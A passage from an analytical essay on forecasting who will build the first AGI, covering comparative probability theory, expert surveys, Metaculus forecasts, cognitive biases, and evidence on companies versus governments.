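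The centroid also changes with the length of the list. If the forecaster merges open source, emergence and accident into "everything else" and still ranks that entry last, the company path rises from 45.7% to 61.1%. The merged ranking adds a little information, since it implies that the three paths together are no more likely than the government path, but hardly enough to justify a rise of fifteen percentage points. The centroid is reasonable when someone has to enter a number in a spreadsheet, but it would be a mistake to quote the 45.7% as a forecast.

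### Comparisons and decisions that stay open

A ranking of single paths often doesn't show which groups of paths are more likely. If a ranking of five paths puts a company first, a government second and an open project third, the probabilities could be 60%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 4%. The company would then be twice as likely to build the first AGI as the government and the open project combined. But the probabilities could also be 35%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and then the government and the open project together would be more likely than the company to build it, at 50% to 35%.

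The extreme cases provide a quick test of whether the order is enough to compare two groups of paths. If one group has at least as many members as the other among the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, it is at least as likely, whatever the numbers are. "Company or open source" passes this test against "government or emergence". "Company" fails against "government or open source", because it has only one of the top three and they have two. The five paths form 90 pairs of groups with no path in common, and the order is enough to compare 64 of these pairs, leaving 26 open.

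Decisions are harder still, because they depend on costs as well as probabilities. Suppose an agreement that lets inspectors into state laboratories would cost $10 million and save $50 million if a government builds the first AGI. The expected saving is $50 million × p2, so the agreement pays for itself only if p2 is above 10/50, or 20%. The ordering allows p2 to be anything from 0% to 50%, so it can't settle whether the agreement is worth making.

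The two people in the first section who agreed on the order but not on the numbers would therefore disagree about this precaution. The one who gave the government path 22% expects the precaution to save 11 for a cost of 10, and would narrowly choose to buy it. The one who gave that path 6% expects it to save only 3. All four formulas in the table put the government path above 20%, the threshold at a cost of 10, so they all favor buying. If the cost rises to 12, the threshold becomes 24%, and the rank-reciprocal formula gives a different answer from the other three. Both people's figures also assume that AGI arrives. If there is an even chance that it never does, neither of them should pay 10.

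An ordering is enough for some decisions. If we still assume that AGI arrives, a precaution against the company path is always worth taking if its threshold is below 20%, and one against the accident path is never worth taking if its threshold is above 20%. The order can also be enough when there is money for only one of two precautions. Suppose they cost the same and save the same amount, one if a company wins and the other if a government does. The company precaution is then at least as good. But if the government precaution saves 80 and the company one only 50, the company precaution is better only if a company is more than 1.6 times as likely to win as a government, and the order doesn't give that ratio.

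Additional comparisons can partly replace numerical estimates. Suppose the forecaster adds that the company path is no more likely than the government and open-project paths combined. The company path then has a probability between 20% and 50%, and the government path between 16.7% and 50%. These ranges don't settle whether the inspection agreement is worthwhile at a cost of 10, but at a cost of 8 it is worthwhile under every set of probabilities that fits the comparisons. Regoli describes this use of comparisons as a first step in finding out someone's probabilities that doesn't require the person to compare everything.

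### When comparisons contradict each other

Once forecasters start comparing groups of paths, they can contradict themselves without noticing. Comparative probability, the theory of judgements of the form "A is at least as likely as B", deals with how to prevent this. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, lists five conditions that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed for such judgements:

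- A certainty is more likely than an impossibility.
- Every event is at least as likely as an impossibility.
- If A is at least as likely as B, and B is at least as likely as C, then A is at least as likely as C.
- Of any two events, at least one is at least as likely as the other.
- If C cannot happen together with A or with B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C".

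The last condition means that anyone who ranks a government above emergence must also rank "government or accident" above "emergence or accident". Ordinary probabilities always meet all five conditions. De Finetti suspected that, conversely, any comparisons meeting the conditions would fit some set of probabilities, at least for a finite number of events. *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* (Snow, 2005) traces this conjecture to de Finetti's 1949 reply to his friend George Pólya, a mathematician who thought that numbers should play little part in describing beliefs.

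Ten years later, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that de Finetti was wrong. Their counterexample has five possibilities, exactly one of which is true. The version Snow gives includes the four judgements below, where the letters could stand for the five paths in any order.

| Judged more likely | Judged less likely |
|---|---|
| A or C or D | B or E |
| A or E | C or D |
| B or C | A or D |
| D | A or C |

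If some set of probabilities fitted these judgements, the four on the left would add up to more than the four on the right. But both columns add up to 2A + B + 2C + 2D + E, so no probabilities fit. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that someone could hold these four judgements, along with a ranking of all 32 combinations of the five possibilities, and still meet every one of de Finetti's conditions. Delgrande and Renne, in *The Logic of Qualitative Probability*, present the same example as a set of possible worlds.

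Snow turns the problem into a bet in which, for each row, a person chooses between two tickets, one paying a dollar if the left side is true and the other paying a dollar if the right side is true. Someone with these opinions takes the four tickets on the left and expects to do better than with the four on the right. But both sets pay two dollars if A, C or D is true, and one dollar if B or E is true. The person cannot lose money by preferring the left, but firmly expects a difference in payoff that cannot exist.

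Dana Scott supplied the missing condition in 1964, building on the work of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. It says that if every possibility appears as often on the likelier side of a list of comparisons as on the other, the comparisons must all be ties. When this condition replaces the last of de Finetti's, complete comparisons of a finite number of events always fit some set of probabilities. Forecasters who have compared several groups of paths can check their comparisons by writing them in two columns and counting how often each path appears in each column.

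A plain ranking of five mutually exclusive paths needs no check for coherence, because some set of probabilities always fits it, such as 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15. The reverse ranking, with accident first and company last, fits the same numbers in the opposite order. All 120 ways to rank five paths without ties are coherent, so coherence gives no reason to prefer one over another. Defending a ranking requires evidence about the paths themselves.

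### The case for comparing without numbers

Several people who worked on the foundations of probability thought comparisons were more basic than numbers, whereas the discussion so far has treated an ordering as a forecast with most of the information missing. *Probing the Quantitative–Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) quotes the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who in 1940 called comparisons such as "more likely than" an expression of "the primordial intuition of probability". Koopman thought mathematicians construct numbers from those comparisons under very special conditions. The economist John Maynard Keynes had taken a similar view earlier.

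There are also practical reasons for this view. People can often say which of two events is more likely even when they can't give a probability for either, and Ibeling and colleagues note that comparisons also seem more reliable and more stable over time than point estimates. Sometimes a comparison is all a person needs. Delgrande and Renne give the example of a voter who thinks her second-choice candidate is more likely to win than her first choice, and votes accordingly.

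Koopman's point suggests a way to learn more from people who dislike giving numbers, though it does not make the five-path ordering itself more informative. In his early work, de Finetti derived numerical probabilities from comparisons alone by adding enough other events that the person considers equally likely. For the inspection agreement, one extra comparison is enough. A forecaster who refuses to give a probability for the government path might still say whether it is more or less likely than drawing the one red ball from a bag of five balls. If the forecaster says it is more likely, their probability for it is above 20%, and the precaution is worth taking.

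The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has developed another alternative, ranking theory, which measures how firmly a person disbelieves something. In *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory* (2017), he gives each possibility a rank of 0, 1, 2 or more. A rank of 0 means that the person does not disbelieve the possibility at all, and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief. At least one possibility must have rank 0. For illustration, a forecaster might give the company path 0, government 1, open source 2, emergence 4 and accident 5.

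Ranking theory gives a group of paths the lowest rank of any path in it, rather than adding their probabilities. "Government or open source" has rank 1, the lower of 1 and 2, so this forecaster disbelieves it and believes that a company will build the first AGI. This settles how the company path compares with the next two together, which the plain ordering leaves open. But the forecaster has had to say something much stronger than "most likely". Someone who thinks a company has a 30% chance and every other path has less would not normally say they believe it will be a company. They would probably give several paths a rank of 0, which means suspending judgement between them.

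Taking the lowest rank also means that a group of disbelieved possibilities is itself disbelieved, however many it contains. In the earlier example, eleven companies each have an 8.3% chance of winning. A forecaster who disbelieves that each company will win, and gives each win rank 1, must also give rank 1 to "one of the eleven wins". The forecaster must then disbelieve that any of them will win, although their combined probability is 91%. This is a version of the lottery paradox, and Spohn takes it to show that belief is not simply high probability. He leaves open how ranks and probabilities are related.

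Some ordinary probabilities behave in much the same way. Snow uses the set 16/31, 8/31, 4/31, 2/31 and 1/31, or about 52%, 26%, 13%, 6% and 3%. Each path is likelier than all the paths below it combined, so when two groups have no path in common, the group containing the highest-ranked path is likelier. People who read a ranking this way are assuming one very particular set of probabilities out of the many that fit it.

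The ranks in Spohn's theory also give more than an order, because the gaps between them matter. If the forecaster learned that no company would succeed, the ranks of the other four paths would each fall by 1, leaving government at 0 and emergence at 3. Someone who started with emergence at 3 instead of 4 would have the same order, but would end up with emergence at 2 and so disbelieve it less firmly. A plain list of paths does not include these gaps, so ranking theory cannot help a forecaster who has only a list. The theory is also less useful for decisions like the one about inspectors. Spohn (2025), in *Rank-based decision theory and conditional deontic logic*, calls its extension to decisions "wanting" and proposes modifying the only version so far, which dates from 2000.

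### "Neither is likelier"

De Finetti's fourth condition requires that any two events be comparable in probability. Spohn reports that Keynes thought rational principles determine how probable things are on given evidence, but granted that these principles often do not allow two probabilities to be compared. A forecaster asked whether a government or an open project is more likely to build the first AGI might likewise reply that the two probabilities cannot be compared.

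That reply could mean that the two are equally likely, or that the forecaster has no view on how they compare. Konek gives an example of the latter, in which someone is not more confident that copper will cost over £2 a pound in 2025 than that nickel will cost over £3, nor less confident, nor equally confident.

A small change to the question helps to tell the two meanings apart. Suppose a forecaster considers a government and an open project equally likely, and gives the accident path some chance, however small. "Open project or accident" must then be more likely than "government", because the accident path adds to the open project's probability. A forecaster who accepts this was probably reporting a tie. One who still cannot say which is more likely had no comparison to begin with, so writing down 15% for each would be a mistake.

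The best argument for allowing this answer is that opinions should be no more specific than the evidence for them. Konek quotes the philosopher James M. Joyce, who thinks that giving exact probabilities often amounts to pretending to have "lots and lots of information that you simply don't have". Much of the information that would help compare states with open projects is secret, so the argument has some force here. Requiring people to compare every pair also seems to cause inconsistencies. Regoli notes that this requirement appears to be the source of the conflict in most published examples where people's comparisons break de Finetti's conditions.

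"Neither" needs a precise meaning, or forecasters could use it to avoid every hard question. A forecaster can describe their opinion with several sets of probabilities instead of one, and call A at least as likely as B only if that is true in every set. Suppose one set has company 80%, government 10%, open source 6%, emergence 3% and accident 1%, and another swaps the figures for government and open source. The company path is first, emergence fourth and accident last in both sets, but government is second in one and open source is second in the other, so the forecaster leaves that pair unranked.

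A forecaster who leaves some comparisons open is still responsible for those that follow from their other opinions. In another of Konek's examples, a game-show contestant thinks the car is more likely to be behind door a than door b, and more likely to be behind b than c, but has no further opinions. The contestant can reasonably have no view on whether the car is more likely to be behind a than behind "b or c". But every set of probabilities that fits the contestant's opinions makes "a or c" more likely than "b or c", so having no view on that comparison is a failure to work out the consequences.

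A forecaster can therefore defend saying that neither of two paths is likelier if they can describe two sets of probabilities that both fit the evidence but rank the paths in opposite orders. If the sets differ only because a term is undefined, as with the two meanings of "open source" in the previous section, that answer is not defensible, because the forecaster only needs to choose a definition to compare the paths.

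Leaving a pair unranked allows a wider range of probabilities. Suppose a company comes first, then a government and an open project in no order, then emergence and accident in no order. Open source can then have a probability of up to 50% instead of 33%, and accident up to 25% instead of 20%. A funder who can afford to prepare for only one of an unranked pair will still have to choose. They might pick the cheaper preparation, or the one that would be harder to arrange later, and neither choice would commit them to a view about which path is likelier.

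## Asking experts and forecasters

All 120 strict rankings of five paths are coherent, so choosing among them takes evidence. People with little evidence can ask those who know more about AI or have a good record as forecasters. Surveys of AI experts are usually about when AGI will arrive, and only a few have covered who will build it.

### The Oxford survey of 2011

On 16 January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, polled people at its conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41%. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from business and other academic fields.

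The form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents had to assume that such a machine was possible. The question was what type of organisation was most likely to develop one first, and respondents had to write a probability in each of six boxes. Three boxes were for large institutions (industry, academia, and the military or government). The others were for individuals and small independent groups, open-source projects, and any "other" source, which respondents had to name.

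Respondents gave industry, academia and military/government the highest estimates, and generally gave lower ones to the other three options. Sandberg and Bostrom found no statistically significant differences among the estimates for these three leaders. Under "other", respondents wrote in an accident during a narrow AI project, the finance industry, something "environmental bacterial", an unknown source and an unattributable one.

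Accidental creation therefore had no box of its own, and neither did emergence from many systems. Accidental creation appears in the results only because somebody thought of it. The fault-tree experiments showed that people give too little probability to causes that a list leaves under "other", so the low estimates for the "other" box are weak evidence that AI experts in 2011 considered an accident unlikely.

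Sandberg and Bostrom conclude only that a large organisation is more likely to develop AGI first than a smaller project. Their data do not support a more detailed ranking. "No significant difference" between industry, academia and the military means that any gaps in the average answers were small compared with the disagreement between respondents, not that respondents thought the three equally likely. Suppose each respondent's figure for industry minus their figure for academia had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (an invented number). The average of 35 such differences would have a standard error of 25/√35, or 4.2 points. A gap of less than about 8.5 points would then fail the usual test of significance. Either industry or academia could therefore have been a clear favourite among the people at the conference without the survey detecting it.

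Even the modest conclusion applies only to the opinions of a self-selected group, and Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results with "a large grain of salt". Some respondents came in groups whose members probably shared views, so the 35 forms contained fewer than 35 independent opinions. Answers about who would build the machine did not differ significantly by respondents' field, but with only six philosophers and eight AI researchers, the survey could have detected only a very large difference.

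One respondent pointed out that military and government AI draws on industry and academia. The survey report presumes that a state would take over any breakthrough that looked strategically important. If so, the three leading answers would be hard to tell apart in practice as well as statistically.

The survey also asked how good or bad the consequences would be. Respondents who thought open source was more likely also tended to give a higher probability to an extremely good outcome, with a correlation of 0.64. Perhaps they hoped for open development and let that hope affect their forecasts. But the correlation could also arise if respondents believed that open projects are safer, since they should then be more optimistic the more likely they think open source is.

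### Who would be most dangerous

A survey from two years earlier asked how harmful AGI would be if similar groups built it. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the answers of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and 17 of the 21 were doing AI research. They gave separate estimates of the probability of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to seem human, came from an open-source project, the US military, or a for-profit company.

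Their answers differed widely. Four people put the risk above 60% regardless of who built the system. Only four gave the same estimate in all three cases, so most thought the builder mattered, but they disagreed about which builder was riskiest. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by a group that studies the future of AI, also reports a lack of consensus. Some respondents mainly feared the AGI itself, and others feared the people who would control it.

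None of these answers gives the probability that a company, the military or an open project will build AGI first, and ranking the builders by danger can produce a different order from ranking them by probability. Suppose someone gives a company an 85% chance of being first and the US military 5%, and puts the risk of a bad outcome at 20% if a company is first and 60% if the military is. This person considers military AGI three times as dangerous but a company far more likely to be first. The overall chance of a bad outcome is therefore 17% from a company (85% × 20%) and only 3% from the military (5% × 60%).

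In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) also asked respondents to imagine US$100 billion a year for AGI research. Respondents moved their predicted dates by only a few years, and they particularly doubted the value of concentrating the money on a few approaches. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and several expected so much money to slow progress. If they were right, a small group would have been at little disadvantage against a rich company or a state in reaching AGI first.

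Goertzel and colleagues think these doubts are sincere because the respondents would have benefited most from the money. This is reasonable, but researchers in universities and small organisations also have a motive to believe that small teams can win.

### Current forecasts

More recent figures come from Metaculus. In November 2021 the site opened a set of questions whose titles all start with *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*. Each question covers a different type of organisation the group might belong to. Visitors can enter a probability, and the site publishes the median.

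| Type of organisation | Median | Mean | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit corporation | 87% | – | 129 | October 2026 |
| Government project | 11% | – | 97 | October 2026 |
| Nationalised organisation | 12% | 14.3% | 69 | Earlier |
| Non-profit corporation | 10% | 18.0% | 71 | Earlier |
| University | 4% | 5.5% | 92 | About October 2024 |

These figures put companies ahead of governments by about eight to one. In the Manifold market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, the winner also has to be the first to reveal AGI publicly, so its odds are not directly comparable with these figures.

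The figures in the table add up to more than 100%, which could mean that the forecasters are incoherent. But the figures come from different dates, so it is fairer to add up figures from the same time. Around October 2024, forecasters gave for-profit corporations 89%, government projects 10%, non-profit corporations 10% and universities 4%, a total of 113%.

Part of the excess may come from overlapping categories. The questions are about whether the research group will be "part of" an organisation, and a group can be part of several. For example, a company's laboratory could belong to a government project, and many universities are non-profit corporations. If forecasters had such cases in mind, the total should exceed 100%.

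Asking the questions separately could also inflate the total. A different crowd answers each question, and each question names only one outcome, as in the experiment in which doctors' estimates for four outcomes added up to 164%. The use of medians can't explain the excess. When the median for for-profit corporations was 90%, Metaculus showed a mean of 84.7%, and adding the means for non-profits and universities brings the total to 108%, without counting governments.

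Putting all the options in one question helped only a little. Forecasts on Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) at one point added up to 106%, with for-profit groups at 76%, governments at 15%, non-profits and the open-source community at 5% each, universities at 4% and anything else at 1%. This question is about transformative AI rather than AGI, so the 15% for governments does not contradict the 11% in the other set. It is also the only one of these questions to include open source, which forecasters considered much less likely than government.

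The forecasts for individual organisations fit the broader ones fairly well. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened in August 2025. After 61 people had answered, Alphabet (Google's parent company) had a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. With 78 forecasters, Alphabet had 33.1%, and Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, at 26.4% to 21.6%. The three firms' combined 81% leaves some room for other companies within the 87% for all for-profit corporations. The question had 98 forecasters in October 2026.

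About a hundred volunteers is a small sample, and they have little reason to update their answers. The for-profit question stays open until the end of 2039 and may not resolve until the end of 2099. Only 11 people joined it while its median fell from 90% to 87%. A stable forecast on such a question may reflect old answers that nobody has revised.

A more careful exercise produced a much higher estimate for governments. For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney held a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Participants assumed that by the end of 2035 somebody in the United States would develop an AI system that makes leading AI research teams ten times faster. They estimated the probability that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first such system. Their average was 34%,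 with 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the policy experts. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%.

The definition accounts for some of the gap between 34% and 11%. A project counted as government-led if the government decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model, even if a company did the work. The 34% therefore includes 9% for a single private contractor and 3% for a company that the government compels by law. Without those two cases, 22% remains, most of it for a government-led consortium of laboratories that might be private. The two forecasts also differ in threshold and country, so one can't be converted exactly into the other.

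Workshop participants ranked the forms of government project similarly but sometimes gave them quite different probabilities, and discussion hardly changed their minds. Both they and Metaculus forecasters considered private development more likely than a government project, though the two groups gave very different probabilities.

### Combining experts who disagree

When experts give only rankings, combining them by majority vote can produce a circular result even if each expert is consistent. Suppose one expert ranks company above government above open source, a second ranks government above open source above company, and a third ranks open source above company above government. By two votes to one, the group ranks company above government, government above open source, and open source above company.

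Voting on two paths at a time would hide the problem without solving it. If the group first votes on company against government, company wins and then loses to open source. If it first votes on government against open source, government wins and then loses to company. The path left out of the first vote wins the second, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result.

If the three experts picked their rankings at random, a circle would arise in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. If nearly all real experts put companies first, their rankings would have no circle at the top but could still have one among the lower paths.

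Averaging probabilities avoids circular rankings because the averages can always be put in order from highest to lowest, apart from ties. These illustrative probabilities match the three rankings.

| Expert | Company | Government | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| Third | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Average | 43.3% | 26.7% | 30.0% |

The average puts company first, then open source, then government. This overrules two of the three majorities, and any ordering would have to overrule at least one. The result also depends on how confident each expert is, so it can't be worked out from their rankings alone. If the first expert changed to 40% for company, 35% for government and 25% for open source, their ranking would stay the same, but the averages would become 33.3%, 31.7% and 35%, putting open source first.

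Averages also have the advantage of adding up to 100% whenever each expert's probabilities do, whereas medians may not; those in the table are 35%, 20% and 35%, which total 90%. But a median is less sensitive to one overconfident expert, which is a good reason for a public website to use it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney used averages, after checking whether each participant's figures for the five forms of government project added up to that person's overall figure. Seven of the eleven participants' totals matched exactly, three were off by one percentage point, and one was off by eight. More complicated statistical methods gave broadly similar results.

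### Good stories and weak rivals

Combining opinions does not remove mistakes that most of the experts share. One such mistake is the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiment on it in 1983. Students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

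Professional forecasters made the same error. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The second group gave a higher probability on average, even though relations could also be suspended without an invasion. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

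Stories about AGI can mislead in the same way. The claim "a government builds the first AGI" may sound more convincing if a spy agency first learns that a rival state is close to AGI, the president then takes over a company's laboratories, and the combined team succeeds within a year. Each added step makes the next more believable but the whole story less probable. Five steps that each have an 80% chance, given the steps before, have a combined chance of 33%. A forecaster who compares a detailed story about one path with a bare description of another will tend to favour the detailed one.

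The Metaculus figures may contradict each other. Metaculus showed 10% for government projects and, at the same time, 12% for nationalised organisations. If every nationalised organisation counts as a government project, the second figure should not exceed the first. However, the two questions had different forecasters, some of whom may not have counted a nationalised company as a government project. Asking the same people for both figures together, as the workshop did with its five scenarios, would make a real contradiction easy to spot.

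Another mistake, the alternative-outcomes effect, affects how secure the leading path seems. In the first section's raffle example, it made a chance feel better against many weak rivals than against one strong one. Windschitl and Wells also tested whether the effect occurs when the outcome being judged is already the most likely. Participants read that Randy cleaned 30 of a university's 50 classrooms each week. In one version, four other students cleaned 7, 5, 5 and 3 classrooms, and in the other, a single student cleaned the remaining 20. Participants judged how likely it was that Randy had cleaned a particular room.

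Randy's chance was 60% in both versions. On a 21-point scale labelled in words, people rated it 13.9 on average when he had four weak rivals and 11.9 when he had one strong rival. A separate group used a scale of percentages, and their ratings did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

The effect can also make a chance below 50% seem better than even. In another study, participants imagined holding 21 of 88 raffle tickets, a 24% chance of winning. When nobody else held more than 15, they rated their chance well above "as likely as unlikely" on a scale labelled in words. The effect also influenced some choices. Of 80 people offered a place in one of two real raffles with equal chances, 65% chose the one in which no rival had several entries. In a study about a hurricane, however, a strong rival location made people less concerned about their own town but did not change how inclined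 they were to leave.

This effect works in the opposite direction from partition dependence. Listing more rivals to the company path tends to lower the probability that forecasters give it, but when readers already have the figure, dividing the rivals makes it feel higher. Windschitl and Wells suspect that the effect is stronger outside the laboratory, where nobody knows the true probabilities. Asking for percentages offers some protection, which is a point in favour of the 2011 survey's design.

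### Forecasters' record on AI

Forecasters with good records might avoid some of these mistakes. The best known are superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a regular survey of forecasts about AI, uses the term for people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, or were highly accurate on the public site Good Judgment Open. They earned those records mostly on geopolitical questions.

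They have done worse on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

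Several of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of US$90 billion by the end of 2026, and they reached US$100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year.

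Not every forecast was too slow. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI very rapidly approaches superintelligence, was somewhat too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's co-writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised that figure to about 75%.

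All the forecasts that Todd scored are about pace or its economic effects, not who will build AGI. A forecaster can be wrong about pace and still rank the paths correctly, for example by expecting every path to take twice as long as it really will. But an error about pace can distort the ranking if speed helps some paths more than others. Participants in the workshop on the US government thought that rapid progress might leave it too little time to launch a successful project. A forecaster who agreed but expected slow progress may have given governments too high a probability.

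Company leaders predicted the pace of AI progress most accurately, perhaps because they could see unreleased systems and their own companies' plans. But being right about pace doesn't show skill in ranking paths. Their inside knowledge also gives them useful information about rival companies, but less about secret state projects, and they have an obvious interest in saying that a company will build AGI first.

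A month before IBM's Watson computer played two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, respondents to the 2011 survey gave it a median 64.5% probability of winning, and it won. This was their one AI forecast with a quick answer, which is far too little to judge them by. Later forecasters disagreed with them about who would build AGI. The survey respondents could not say whether academia or industry was more likely to, whereas MaxR's Metaculus question about universities had a median of 4% in about October 2024. No one can say which group was right until AGI arrives, and even then a single outcome would be weak evidence of either group's skill.

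AI systems can now also make such forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters. But "if AGI arrives, who will have built it?" is a conditional question, and Alexander reports that in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

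To find out who is good at forecasting paths to AGI, researchers would need short-term questions about those paths. They could ask whether a state laboratory will train one of the world's ten most capable models by the end of 2027, or whether volunteers will improve a published model enough to overtake the best closed one. Forecasters' accuracy on a few dozen such questions would be better evidence of their skill at ranking the likely builders of AGI than their accuracy on questions about mathematics benchmarks or company revenue.

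## Evidence on companies, governments and open projects

On 3 December 2026, both the most capable AI model available to the public and the most capable one whose weights anyone could download came from companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323.

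Companies are clearly ahead today. How well their lead predicts who will build the first AGI depends on why they are ahead and whether a government or a group of volunteers could overtake them.

### Companies

A company could build the first AGI by continuing what the leading firms do now. They sell access to their models and spend the income, along with their investors' money, on computing power to train better models.

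Computing power is the best reason to expect their lead to last. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. AI laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments, so a firm with ten times as much can test far more ideas and check whether they still work at a large scale. The richest firms also attract researchers more easily. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The essay concludes, from limited evidence, that poorer laboratories probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in computing power through cleverness or copying.

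If a tenfold gap is that hard for Chinese companies to overcome, it should be harder still for volunteers. A rich state could once have closed such a gap easily. Levin and Maas wrote in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon, each took about 0.4% of US GDP at their peak. A similar effort on AGI would have cost about US$80 billion a year, which they considered effectively beyond the means of the private sector. Companies can now spend on that scale. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Epoch AI describes their construction of data centres as larger than either programme at its peak. The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' effort on AGI, because their data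 centres also serve paying customers, whereas the Manhattan Project had a single aim.

The companies' real lead may be larger than their lead in published scores. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. But Moonshot and Amazon may hold back models too, so counting unreleased models wouldn't necessarily widen the gap.

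Companies can also use their best models to speed up their own research. The firms with the most computing power can run the most copies of these models, so their lead could grow even if their rivals' computing power grew at the same rate. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

A lead of this kind is much weaker evidence if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Levin and Maas describe a case in which a single theoretical discovery, which takes almost no resources to apply, suddenly makes existing technology generally intelligent. A mathematician at a university could make such a discovery. Fletcher and Khan's *Pathways to AGI* traces how products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini came to dominate, and warns against assuming that this was inevitable. They look for small decisions that had large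 effects and for abandoned projects that might have succeeded instead. They ask which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence, rather than which model is smartest. Their history can explain how today's leaders got ahead, but it is less useful for estimating how often other kinds of project succeed, because it mainly follows commercial products.

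Companies have a good record with new ideas. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. Each began when a leading laboratory made an advance and pulled ahead. Others then worked out what it had done and copied it. Three eras of one technology are a small sample, but they suggest that the laboratories with the most computing power often find the next idea too.

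A company may not need to find the missing idea itself. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had come close to reproducing it. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. If a university published the missing idea and using it took a great deal of computing power, a company would probably be the first to build AGI with it. Companies' present lead would matter little only if the idea made that much computing power unnecessary.

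### Governments

A state could overtake the companies by outspending them or by taking one over. Levin and Maas argue that spending works only after scientists have turned the problem into an engineering problem. In 1932, the United States could have devoted 40% of its GDP to the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew which smaller problems to solve. Levin and Maas call the later stage, when a massive project could succeed within a few years, the "runway".

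The US government has misjudged this before. From 1983 to 1993, its defence research agency, DARPA, spent about US$100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued what people would now call AGI. Levin and Maas thought that the field had probably not reached the runway even in 2020, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded it. By that test, investors now behave as if the field has reached the runway. If it has, the companies are already on it, and a state could no longer get ahead just by outspending private firms.

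Plans for government involvement often don't distinguish between funding, control and takeover, but only a project that the state directs belongs on the government path. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. It mainly proposed support for industry, including long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a defence rating that would give their supplies priority. Companies could have kept doing the research under that plan.

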